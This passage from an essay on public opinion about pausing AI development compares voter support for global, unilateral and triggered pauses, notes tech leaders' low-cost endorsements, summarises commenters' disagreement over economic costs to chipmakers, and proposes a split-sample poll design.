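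Business leaders' behavior fits this explanation. According to Grech, Musk's three-word reply to Amodei required no sacrifice from him. Musk also signed the 2023 letter, then built one of the companies it was meant to restrain. In January, Hassabis offered to support a pause if everyone else paused, which similarly required no sacrifice.

But the ease of approving an ideal can't easily explain why the voters preferred a global pause to the triggered ones. Agreeing to pause after a disaster is even easier, because nobody has to give up anything until the disaster happens. The voters also gave moderate support to shutting AI down for decades, which would be very expensive, and strongly opposed never building AGI, so they were evidently not approving every ideal on the list. The explanation works better for the gap in support between a global and a unilateral pause, though there is also a sound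 strategic reason for that gap.

Commenters on *We're Not Ready* disagreed about whether the public would support a pause despite its economic costs. One thought the public would already back a strongly enforced global pause. Another replied that a pause of more than ten years would have to cover hardware, which would effectively dismantle Nvidia, hurt TSMC and cause large losses of jobs and savings. That commenter said people would not support this. A third thought the damage would depend on the details, since chipmakers could sell the technology for monitoring compute.

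A pollster could find out by showing half the respondents the option as LessWrong's voters saw it, and telling the other half that the pause might last ten years and cut the value of their retirement savings by a fifth. Respondents should also be told a risk of waiting, such as a one in ten chance that the trigger comes too late.
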